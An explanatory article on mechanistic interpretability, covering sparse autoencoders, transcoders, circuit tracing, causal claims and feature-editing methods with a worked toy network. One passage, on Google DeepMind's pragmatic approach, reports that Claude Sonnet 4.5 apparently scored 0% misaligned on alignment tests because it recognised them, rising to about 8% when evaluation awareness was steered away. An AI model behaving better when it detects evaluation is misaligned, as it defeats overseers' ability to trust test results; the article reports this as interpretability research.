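# Editing sparse features and tracing circuits: what each shows about how a language model works

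## Sparse features, circuits and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out, from a neural network's internal numbers, the steps from input to output. Researchers studying language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly either change a single internal quantity and observe the effect on the output, or map the quantities and connections that produced an output. Since about 2023, both methods have relied increasingly on *features*, which are units that an auxiliary network learns when it is trained to describe the model's internal state using only a few of them at a time.

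The difficulty in studying a language model is knowing what the numbers inside it represent, not getting access to them. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for lay readers by the AI company Anthropic, explains that an experimenter can record every neuron, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running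 total the *residual stream*. The stream itself does no processing. Layers "read" from it by a linear projection and "write" to it by adding a vector back.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several *attention heads* that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then adds a weighted mix of what it reads from those tokens to the current token's stream. An *MLP layer* works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. The simplest nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, another matrix turns the stream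 into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one head or MLP layer added to it. But the stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

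### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons respond to one thing, while others, called *polysemantic* neurons, respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports both kinds in the image classifier InceptionV1. Some of its neurons respond to curves at a particular angle, and another responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on Korean text, HTTP requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

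The leading explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example small enough to check by hand. Three properties are each represented by an arrow of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to the others. If only the first property is present, with strength t, measuring along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, so the strengths of all three properties are recovered exactly from two dimensions. If all three are present at equal strength, however, the arrows cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present. The scheme works only when the properties are *sparse*, meaning that few of them occur at once.

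Networks can learn such arrangements on their own during training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five properties into two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Higher-dimensional spaces have far more room because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, packing properties together this way causes interference, in which one active property looks like slight activity in others.

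It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models, and neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on/off neuron and four properties, A to D, which never occur together and each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Neurons also give mixed responses when features lie along perpendicular directions that are rotated relative to the neurons. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The cause matters because a better choice of directions can undo a rotation, and often the overlap from superposition, but it cannot separate A from B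 once a single on/off neuron has merged them.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If the meaningful directions do not line up with neurons, one has to look for them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does this by learning a large dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild the model's internal vectors, using only a few at a time. Let h be the vector at some chosen place in the model, for example the residual stream after layer 6. The SAE writes it as

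h = b + Dz + e

Here b is a constant vector. Each column of D is a direction, and D has many more columns than h has entries. The vector z holds one activation per column, nearly all of them zero on any given token. The error e is the part of h that the dictionary does not reconstruct. A *feature* is one of the dictionary's directions together with the activation that scales it on each token.

A simple encoder computes the activations, originally as z = ReLU(Wh + c), where W is a learned matrix and c is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts W, D and the constants to reduce both the squared length of e and a penalty on the activations, usually the sum of the activations. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the largest few activations. Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder over stronger mathematical solvers partly because a stronger solver might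 find features that the model itself cannot access. Their main example splits an MLP layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, learned from 8 billion recorded activation vectors.

The equation is exact for any dictionary, good or bad, because e is defined as whatever is left over. It is therefore no evidence that the columns of D are directions the model uses. The error can also be substantial. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 1–15% of the variance in its SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model. The researcher picks the size of the dictionary in advance, so it is not a count of anything in the model. Shi and colleagues don't call the learned units features, because a match with the model's own features still has to be shown. They also cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close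 to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

An SAE describes a state. It decomposes the vector at one point and leaves open how the model got there. To follow a feature through an MLP layer, one has to go back to the neurons, and a typical feature is a blend of very many of them, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, therefore changed the training target. A *transcoder* takes the input x of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output:

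z = ReLU(Wx + c),  MLP(x) = b + Dz + e

A transcoder has almost the same form, but it imitates the computation of an MLP layer. Each feature detects one direction in the layer's input and adds another to the output, so it represents a step in the computation. The error e is now the part of the MLP layer's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce.

Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the advantage of transcoders with surnames. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that an SAE feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature, after an MLP layer. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish feature could be active on another prompt without activating the later one, because the strength of the connection through the MLP's neurons changes with the input. Between two transcoder features, the direct contribution of the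 first to the second is the first one's activation multiplied by a fixed number, the overlap between the direction the first writes and the direction the second detects. This number is calculated from the weights alone, so it is the same for every prompt.

The fixed number is a property of the transcoder, however, and describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it well. Reports differ on how transcoders compare with SAEs. In a blind comparison of 50 features of each kind, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. They also found transcoders at least as good as SAEs at matching the model for a given sparsity. Shi and colleagues cite contrary results from Gemma Scope, a large public release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, where transcoders did worse than SAEs at all six layers compared. Differences in tuning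 may explain the disagreement.

### Interventions and how to measure them

Once a dictionary is available, an experimenter can edit single features while the model runs. *Ablation* removes a feature's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to a reference average. *Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's direction, or scales its activation, to shift the output. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) lists refusals and in-context learning among the behaviours that researchers have recently steered with SAE features. *Activation patching* replaces an internal value on one prompt with the value it takes on another prompt. For example, Marks and colleagues patch a value from the prompt "The teachers" into the prompt "The teacher" and measure how far the model's output shifts from "is" towards "are".

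The effect is usually measured by the difference between two logits, here the logit of "are" minus that of "is". This equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, show why the difference is more useful than a plain probability. They gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right name is Mary. The model gave the right name a probability of only 49% on average, because many other words can follow. But it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. The logit difference isolates the choice between the two names, so it would not detect an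 edit that raised or lowered both logits equally.

### Circuits

A *circuit* is a subgraph of the model, made up of components and the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the route by which the model computes some behaviour. The idea comes from image recognition, where Olah and colleagues argued that features connect through weights to form small, readable algorithms. In InceptionV1, a neuron that detects a given curve receives positive weights from simpler curve detectors arranged along that curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow this pattern, the result behaved much like the original. They also found that the network spreads a clean car detector over neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, and they use the term "superposition" in describing this circuit.

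The best-known early circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues traced for the Mary and John sentences, a task called indirect object identification. It contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others use this information to reduce attention to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their account had gaps. It failed the hardest of their tests and did not explain the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed all MLP layers after the first.

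Attention heads are coarse units, often as polysemantic as neurons, so researchers combined circuit tracing with sparse features. Marks and colleagues built circuits whose nodes are SAE features, with extra nodes for the SAEs' reconstruction errors. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent shift in circuit discovery from raw neurons to such features. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features to revisit the earlier test task in GPT-2 small, focusing on the roughly one prompt in five that the model gets wrong.

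The 2022 circuit includes "backup" name mover heads, which do not normally carry the name to the output but take over when an experimenter removes the regular name movers. Measuring the output after the removal therefore shows how the model behaves with the backups at work, but not how the intact model arrived at "Mary". Likewise, how the output changes when someone edits a feature is a separate question from how the unedited model reaches its output.

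## What counts as a causal explanation of a model's behaviour

The sentence "this feature causes the model to refuse" can mean at least six different things, and an experiment that supports one may not establish whether the others are true.

- *Association*: across many prompts, the feature's activation helps to predict whether the model refuses.
- *Total effect*: editing the feature changes how often the model refuses, counting every route from the edit to the output and any reaction in the rest of the model.
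- *Mediated effect*: some of the effect of an earlier change, such as a change in the prompt, reaches the output through the feature.
- *Necessity*: without the feature, the refusal goes away.
- *Sufficiency*: the feature can produce the refusal alone, or with a few named helpers.
- *Use*: the unedited model, on this prompt, arrives at its refusal by way of the feature.

People who ask for an explanation usually want the last of these. It is also the hardest to test, because researchers learn about causes mostly by editing the model, and the edited model differs from the one they want to explain.

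### A network small enough to check by hand

Four units are enough to pull these claims apart. The network takes a number x and computes an output y (D is a unit here, not the dictionary matrix):

A = x,  B = A,  C = x,  D = ReLU(A − B − 0.5),  y = 2B + 4D

Let x be 1. Then A, B and C are all 1. D receives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 0, so y is 2. C has no outgoing connection, so it does not affect y. The equations show that the input passes to A and then to B, whose value is multiplied by 2 to give y. D is 0 for every x because A and B are always equal. An experimenter without the equations would have to work this out from tests.

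| Test | Output y | Claim the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| Record C and y over many inputs | Always 2C | C is associated with the output |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | A has a total effect of −2 and is necessary under this edit |
| Set B to 0 | 2 | B has no total effect and is not necessary under this edit |
| Set B to 0 and hold D at 0 | 0 | B has a direct effect of −2 |
| Set C to 0 | 2 | C has no total effect |
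| Set D to 0.5 | 4 | D can raise the output |

Setting B to 0 leaves the output unchanged, even though B supplies all of the output in the unedited network. With B at 0, D receives 1 − 0 − 0.5, so it rises to 0.5 and contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2, exactly replacing B's contribution. The total effect of zero is the sum of a direct effect of −2 and an effect of +2 that D mediates. A researcher who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that B doesn't matter. Setting D to 0.5 could lead to the opposite mistake. The output doubles, which shows that D can change it, but D contributes nothing when the network runs without intervention.

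Attribution, which estimates an effect from the gradient, gives the wrong total effect for B. At x = 1 the slope of y with respect to B is 2, because D is well below its threshold and small changes in B don't activate it. Multiplying that slope by the planned change of −1 predicts a drop of 2, but the true total effect is 0. The estimate is exact for small edits. As B falls from 1 to 0.5, y falls from 2 to 1. As B falls from 0.5 to 0, D switches on and y rises back to 2.

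Whether B appears to have an effect depends on the value the experimenter puts in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and need not be neutral. The alternatives include the component's average over some set of prompts, its value on a contrasting prompt, and the constant that harms the model's performance least. If x is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, B's average is 0.5. When x is 1, replacing B with this average gives an output of 1, an effect of −1, so moving B halfway to zero does more damage here than setting it to zero. The choice may matter less in practice than this example suggests. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of which components a prediction depends on, compared three replacement values in a necessity test and got results within seven percentage points of each other.

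Two standard ways of calculating a mediated effect can also disagree. Zeroing A lowers the output by 2, and we want to know how much of that effect passes through B. If we zero A but hold B at 1, the output stays at 2, which suggests that B mediates the whole effect. If we instead leave A at 1 and give B the value it would have if A were 0, the output again stays at 2, because D replaces B. This suggests that B mediates none of the effect. The results differ because of an interaction: D can replace B only while A is on. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) cites concurrent work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who show that the mediated effect measured by activation patching contains an interaction term of this kind. The term is zero where the model behaves linearly around the values in question.

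### Necessity without sufficiency, and the reverse

Experimenters often test sufficiency by keeping a set of components and zeroing everything else. In the toy network, keeping only B fails because B copies A, which is now 0. Keeping A and B reproduces the output exactly, and so does keeping A and D, because D takes over when B is zeroed. Only the first pair is the route the unedited network takes. B therefore belongs to a smallest sufficient set but is not necessary.

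In trained models, the two notions can also pick out quite different components. *Through the Looking Glass* describes a search of a model's 46,080 components for the smallest set that still yields the model's predicted token when all the others are set to zero. A typical successful set had eight components. Keeping the eight components with the largest contributions worked for only 7% of the same predictions, and keeping eight random ones worked for none of 115 predictions. The large contributors fail because the components that drive them have been removed, which is also why B fails alone. For some predictions, the search failed even after assembling 489 components on average.

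Patching and ablation can disagree even when nothing in the model reacts to the edit. Khemais analyses an idealised model in which several components each add a fixed direction, scaled by an amount that depends on the prompt, and a linear readout turns the sum into a decision. If a component's amount is α on the receiving prompt and α′ on the donor prompt, and the readout gives its direction weight β, then patching the component from the donor changes the readout's score by β(α′ − α), and ablating it changes the score by −βα. Patching depends on how the amount differs between the two prompts, while ablation depends only on the amount on the receiving prompt, so either effect can be large when the other is small.

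Suppose a model answers "yes" when −3 + p + q is positive. On the receiving prompt p and q are both 1, so the score is −1 and the answer is "no". On the donor prompt both are 4, so the score is 5 and the answer is "yes". Copying p alone from donor to receiver gives −3 + 4 + 1 = 2, which flips the answer, and copying q alone does the same. Setting either p or q to 0 flips neither answer, because the scores become −2 on the receiving prompt and 1 on the donor prompt. Patching one component at a time therefore suggests that each controls the decision, while ablating one at a time suggests that each is dispensable. The two components do the same job and neither is a backup, but from outside the results look just like a backup taking over. The formulas are exact only if removing one component leaves the others unchanged. Khemais also shows that this condition fails in real transformers when an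 experimenter removes an attention head, because the MLP in the same layer receives the head's output as part of its input.

Setting either C or D to 0 in the intact network changes nothing, and attribution gives both a score of zero, C because its slope is zero and D because it has no activation to remove. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score built from these can separate them. The paper instead measures each candidate's ablation effect twice, with the main component present and with it removed. With B at 0, zeroing D takes the output from 2 to 0, while zeroing C still does nothing. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small can be detected in the same way. A missing effect is therefore poor evidence that a component has no role, although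 leaving D out is correct in an account of how the unedited network computes its answer.

### Pearl's three rungs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl places causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this ladder to interpretability. Their main rule is that evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. They use refusal as their running example.

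On the first rung, a researcher gathers prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, and checks whether a layer's internal representation h predicts refusal. If y records whether the model refused, this means checking whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is *decodable* from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since something earlier in the model might drive both h and the decision. The toy network's unit C is an extreme case, because it predicts the output perfectly but affects nothing.

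For the second rung, the researcher must overwrite h with a chosen value h̃, which Pearl writes as do(h := h̃), and compare refusal rates with and without the edit. A difference shows that intervening at this place changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not show whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, or whether the edit would still work on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

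A counterfactual question is about a single event. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on a particular prompt, we can ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues place three common methods on the ladder. Training an SAE yields a sparse basis that reconstructs activations well. This is first-rung evidence, but researchers often hope to claim that the features correspond to one unique set of concepts. The short labels that a language model writes for each feature are also first-rung evidence. A good label predicts when the feature is active on new text, but not what the feature does to the output, and labels can even score well on random structure. Circuit discovery reaches the second rung, because ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the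 tested prompts. Researchers usually conclude that the circuit is the key mediator of the behaviour, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

The third rung, counterfactuals, is the least settled part of this scheme. Pearl evaluates a counterfactual in three steps: infer the background conditions behind the observed event, change the variable of interest, and work out the result with those conditions held constant. For a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", one counterfactual question is what it would have produced if layer 5 had held the activation from a prompt about the Colosseum. Joshi and colleagues argue that activation patching performs only the middle step, and that most counterfactual claims in the field are really second-rung claims about interventions, worded as counterfactuals.

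A language model with fixed weights and a fixed random seed is deterministic, so rerunning the prompt with one activation changed seems to give the exact counterfactual for that activation, with no background conditions left to infer. But the experimenter still has to choose what else to hold fixed. Without B, the toy network would still have produced 2 if D were allowed to respond, but not if D were held fixed. Rerunning also can't answer questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had not represented the request as harmful, until someone has established which activations carry that concept.

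In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used wording that could suggest a higher rung of the causal ladder than the method reaches. A typical case is a patching result described as "the circuit". When they excused wording that may just be convention, the share fell to 47%. These figures are uncertain because language models did the annotating, under human oversight, and when seven models rated the same claims, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The paper is also inconsistent about "encodes", which its codebook puts on the third rung and its checklist for practitioners puts on the first. The study measures how a reader could interpret the wording, so its results don't mean that half of the underlying findings are wrong.

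### Estimands and identifiability

Most of these confusions begin with a question like "what does this feature do?", which doesn't specify a quantity to measure. An *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. One example is the average change in the logit difference when an experimenter sets this feature to zero on these prompts. An *estimator* is the procedure that approximates the estimand from data.

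The available evidence may not determine the value of an estimand, even a well-defined one. Joshi and colleagues define an *equivalence class* as a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available observations and experiments. A quantity is *identifiable* from that evidence if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the class.

Suppose an experimenter sets A, B, C and D in the toy network to 0 one at a time, always at x = 1, and gets outputs of 0, 2, 2 and 2. A rival network with y = 2A, in which B, C and D have no effect on the output, would produce the same four numbers. These tests identify B's total effect, because it is 0 in both networks, but not its direct effect, which is −2 in the true network and 0 in the rival. Repeating the tests would not distinguish the two networks, however precise the measurements. Zeroing B and D together at x = 1 would, because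 the true network then gives 0 and the rival gives 2. Zeroing B alone at x = 2 would also distinguish them, because the true network gives 6 and the rival gives 4.

Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem. In an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty, one can apply any invertible transformation to the learned activations, reverse it in the decoder, and get exactly the same reconstruction. A sparsity penalty rules out many of these alternatives, but several sparse dictionaries can still score about equally well, so a low training loss doesn't show which one to prefer. More varied data can rule out more of them. Joshi and colleagues describe a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts differing in several concepts at once. Under stated conditions on how the concepts vary, it recovers them uniquely apart from their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in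 the pairs, however, no amount of such data will separate them. The guarantee also covers only how concepts are represented, and a uniquely recovered feature might still have no causal role because the model never computes with it.

Lin and Liu (2026) write in *Position*, a separate paper from the one by Joshi and colleagues, that "validation is not identification." Reproducing the model's output with a circuit or giving a feature a clear label supports a causal claim only under assumptions that authors seldom state. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three: the chosen components must account for all the causal routes, the patch must not activate parallel circuits that are normally inactive, and the output measure must capture the behaviour of interest. Unit D in the toy network violates the second assumption. For SAEs, the assumptions include that the dictionary recovers the model's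 own units and that those units don't split further. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. They read this as evidence that no single correct dictionary exists, but it could also mean that the larger dictionary captured information the smaller one had no room for.

Lin and Liu also audited ten well-known papers, and none had a section on identification assumptions. In eight, a validation score fully or partly replaced a statement of those assumptions. A follow-up on 30 papers also found no such section, but it adds little evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one.

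### Matching evidence to claims

Requiring perfect identification would rule out nearly everything anyone has learned about language models, so intermediate grades of evidence are useful. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades the evidence for four kinds of claim about SAE features.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
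|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | A label based on selected examples that activate it | The description predicts activation on new positive and negative examples | The description survives difficult near-misses and counterexamples, and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts or diagnoses an outcome | A correlation in the training data | Good prediction on held-out data against a relevant baseline | The prediction generalises and is well calibrated; rival methods get the same supervision; checks exclude confounding and data leakage |
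| The feature has a role in the mechanism | The feature is active alongside others, or behaviour changes in an experiment without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect on behaviour | Tests vary the meaning of the input, control for reconstruction error, and examine alternative pathways or dependencies within the circuit |
| The feature can control a task | A few selected successes | The task improves over a baseline, with other abilities also measured | Rival methods get equal care in selection and control; tests cover robustness, side effects and persistence |

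The grades apply to a particular claim in a particular setting, so one paper can hold strong evidence for control and weak evidence for mechanism. In the third row, a successful targeted edit is graded only "moderate". Lamsiyah and colleagues reason that a controlled edit supports a causal claim about the manipulation, but that explaining the unmodified computation requires more. For example, correctly predicting that setting D to 0.5 would raise the output by 2 would pass the moderate test, even though the unedited network never activates D. A failed edit is also ambiguous, because a component that the model does use can seem dispensable under ablation when another route compensates for its loss, as happens with B.

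The survey makes a similar point about the arrows in circuit diagrams. An arrow can stand for a correlation between activations, a geometric match between directions, a gradient-based attribution, or a dependence confirmed by intervention, and each choice can give a different diagram of the same network. In the toy example, a diagram of correlations would join A and C, which are not connected. It would also omit the link from B to D, as would a diagram based on gradients at x = 1, because D never changes without an intervention. Setting B to 0 reveals the link immediately. Whether the link belongs in the diagram depends on whether the diagram is meant to show how the network produces its answer or how it would respond to damage.

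### Whether useful control is enough

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not care which of these claims is true. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 blog post from Google DeepMind, sets out a considered version of this attitude. The company's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now measures progress by *proxy tasks*. These are objective tests on current models that stand in for a more distant goal, such as making future models safe. The team doesn't dismiss ambitious reverse-engineering, but wants its supporters to judge it by the same kind of practical results.

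In the post's main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better despite years of work on them. Google DeepMind concludes that a very incomplete understanding of the model was enough for this.

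Experience with SAEs led the team to the same conclusion. For much of 2024 it tracked reconstruction error and sparsity, but it later found that neither was very informative about what SAEs were good for. It learned more by testing its expectation that classifiers built on sparse features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data, which they mostly did not. The team still rates SAEs highly for discovering things nobody thought to look for. It also lists self-repair, D's reaction in the toy network, among the obstacles to full reverse-engineering, because self-repair makes the results of causal interventions hard to interpret cleanly.

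Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic criterion assumes the identifiability it tries to avoid. Success on a proxy task is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if it rules out internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the real target. They cite the same disappointing SAE classifiers but explain the failure differently. They argue that it was to be expected because the training data did not determine which features should carry over to new data. In their view, practitioners can know when a success will carry over, and what would prevent it, only from a causal claim stated with its assumptions.

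The toy network gives their argument some support. Suppose that an engineer wants to lower the output and finds that fixing B at 0.5 reduces y from 2 to 1 at x = 1. At x = 2 the unedited network gives 4. With B still fixed at 0.5, D receives 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the output becomes 1 + 4 = 5, so the same edit now raises the output. The engineer could not have predicted this from the first result alone, but anyone who knew about the link from B to D could have.

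A pragmatist would answer that the engineer should have tried x = 2. Google DeepMind advises researchers to test on different distributions and to keep asking how a proxy might differ from the goal. Where such tests are possible, they may well take less work than developing a causal theory. Joshi and colleagues concede that extensive robustness testing is a partial solution, and they have not yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance. Their case is stronger where nobody can run the test, including for the future models that the proxy tasks are supposed to represent.

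The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Google DeepMind accepts a falsifiable prediction about an intervention as a proxy task. For example, if one direction mediates refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that a core difficulty in its post's main example is verifying that the behaviour changes because of reduced evaluation awareness and not side effects of the edit. The 8% figure estimates how Sonnet 4.5 behaves when it doesn't recognise a test only if the subtraction works by removing that recognition. If the subtraction also activates a normally inactive pathway to bad behaviour, the edit itself causes part of the 8%.

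## Editing a single sparse feature

Changing one feature's activation and comparing the output with an unedited run measures the total effect of that change. How to interpret this effect depends on which layer and tokens are edited, what value replaces the old activation, how large the change is, and what happens to the part of the model's state that the dictionary doesn't capture.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

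Take an SAE that reads the residual stream after some layer. The experimenter runs its encoder on the vector h to get the activations z, and computes the error e = h − (b + Dz). Changing one activation turns z into z′. The experimenter then decodes z′, adds the error back, and lets the model continue from the result:

h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The constant b and the error e cancel out, so if the edited feature has direction d and its activation goes from a to a′, the procedure simply adds (a′ − a)d to h. The same formula works for a transcoder, with the MLP layer's output in place of h.

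Giving the model only the decoder's output, b + Dz′, also deletes the reconstruction error e, so the result mixes the feature's effect with damage from imperfect reconstruction, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. For example, let h be (3, 1, 0.5), and let the dictionary have two features with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and activations 2.5 and 1. With b at zero, the reconstruction is (2.5, 1, 0) and the error is (0.5, 0, 0.5). Suppose the rest of the model computes a score equal to the first entry plus four times the third, which for h is 3 + 2 = 5. The second feature doesn't affect this score, but if the experimenter sets its activation to 0 and passes on only the reconstruction, (2.5, 0, 0), the score drops to 2.5. With the error added back, the vector is (3, 0, 0.5) and the score stays at 5.

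One could instead pass on the unedited reconstruction, measure the damage, and subtract it. That works here because the score is a weighted sum, but it can fail when later layers are nonlinear. For example, if a later neuron passed on the first entry only when the third exceeded 0.3, the first feature could have an effect in the real model but would have none in the bare reconstruction, where the third entry is 0.

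An SAE's reconstruction can miss a large part of the model's activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, and report that each explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. Keeping the error when editing a feature preserves this variance, though the edited vector may still be one that the model would never produce on its own.

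### Choosing the new value

The common edits differ only in how much of the direction d they add or remove. The table shows this amount for a feature whose average activation is 1, on one token where its activation is 3 and another where it is inactive.

| Edit | Change at activation 3 | Change at activation 0 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −3 | 0 | What would the output be without the feature's contribution? |
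| Mean ablation | −2 | +1 | Does it matter that the feature is more or less active here than usual? |
| Clamping to 10 | +7 | +10 | What happens if the feature has the same activation whatever the input? |
| Steering by +5 | +5 | +5 | How does the model respond to a fixed push in this direction? |
| Multiplying by −1 | −6 | 0 | What happens if the feature's contribution is reversed wherever it is active? |

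Setting a sparse feature to zero is less arbitrary than setting a neuron to zero, because the feature is already at zero on most tokens. Mean ablation instead replaces the feature's activation with its average, which may be a value the feature seldom takes, and this switches the feature on slightly wherever it was off. Mean ablation mainly tests whether variation in the feature's activation affects the output. If a feature is about equally active on every prompt in a task, mean ablation changes little, even where zeroing the feature would ruin the output.

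Zeroing a feature's activation doesn't remove everything in h along the feature's direction d. In the numerical example, zeroing the first feature removes the 2.5 that the encoder assigned to it but leaves 0.5 in the error. *AbsTopK* (2025), a paper on SAEs whose features can take either sign, describes *directional ablation*, which removes the whole component of h along d. Because features overlap, this also removes some of what other features contributed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, define mean ablation similarly, as replacing the component along d with its average. Two papers can therefore use the same term for different edits.

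The best-known example of clamping is from 2024. Templeton and colleagues took a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its maximum activation, the model identified itself as the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature represents the bridge only at very high activations, because the text that typically activates it is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own metric.

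Additive steering is the only edit in the table whose size doesn't depend on the current activation. With a very small push it measures sensitivity. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) steers by the same small amount ε in both directions and calculates the slope of the output F:

[F(h + εd) − F(h − εd)] / 2ε

Here ε is a quarter of the standard deviation of the state's component along d, so the slope measures how the model responds close to states it reaches. A push big enough to change an answer's text may move the state much further from those states.

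Multiplying a feature by a negative factor goes further than removing it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use negative factors because setting features to zero often didn't meaningfully change the model's prediction. In one example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Multiplying a feature that promotes A as the second letter by −1 had only a minor effect on this answer, while multiplying it by −5 had a visible effect. They suspect that such edits cover only part of a mechanism. For example, they found only one feature that promotes A as the second letter, but six that promote D as the first.

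They also call their choice of factors "somewhat ad hoc". If the output responded in proportion to the edit, a factor of −1 would have twice the effect of removing the feature, and −5 would have six times. Such an experiment can show which way a feature pushes the output, but the size of the effect overstates how much the unedited output depended on the feature.

### Where to edit, and how strongly

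An edit at one token affects that position and any later position that attends to it. An edit at every token also changes how the model processes the question. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* ablates at every position except the first, but steers only at the last token of the prompt. Skipping the first position is sensible because attention heads in many transformers give it a lot of weight whatever it contains, so an edit there could disturb everything after it.

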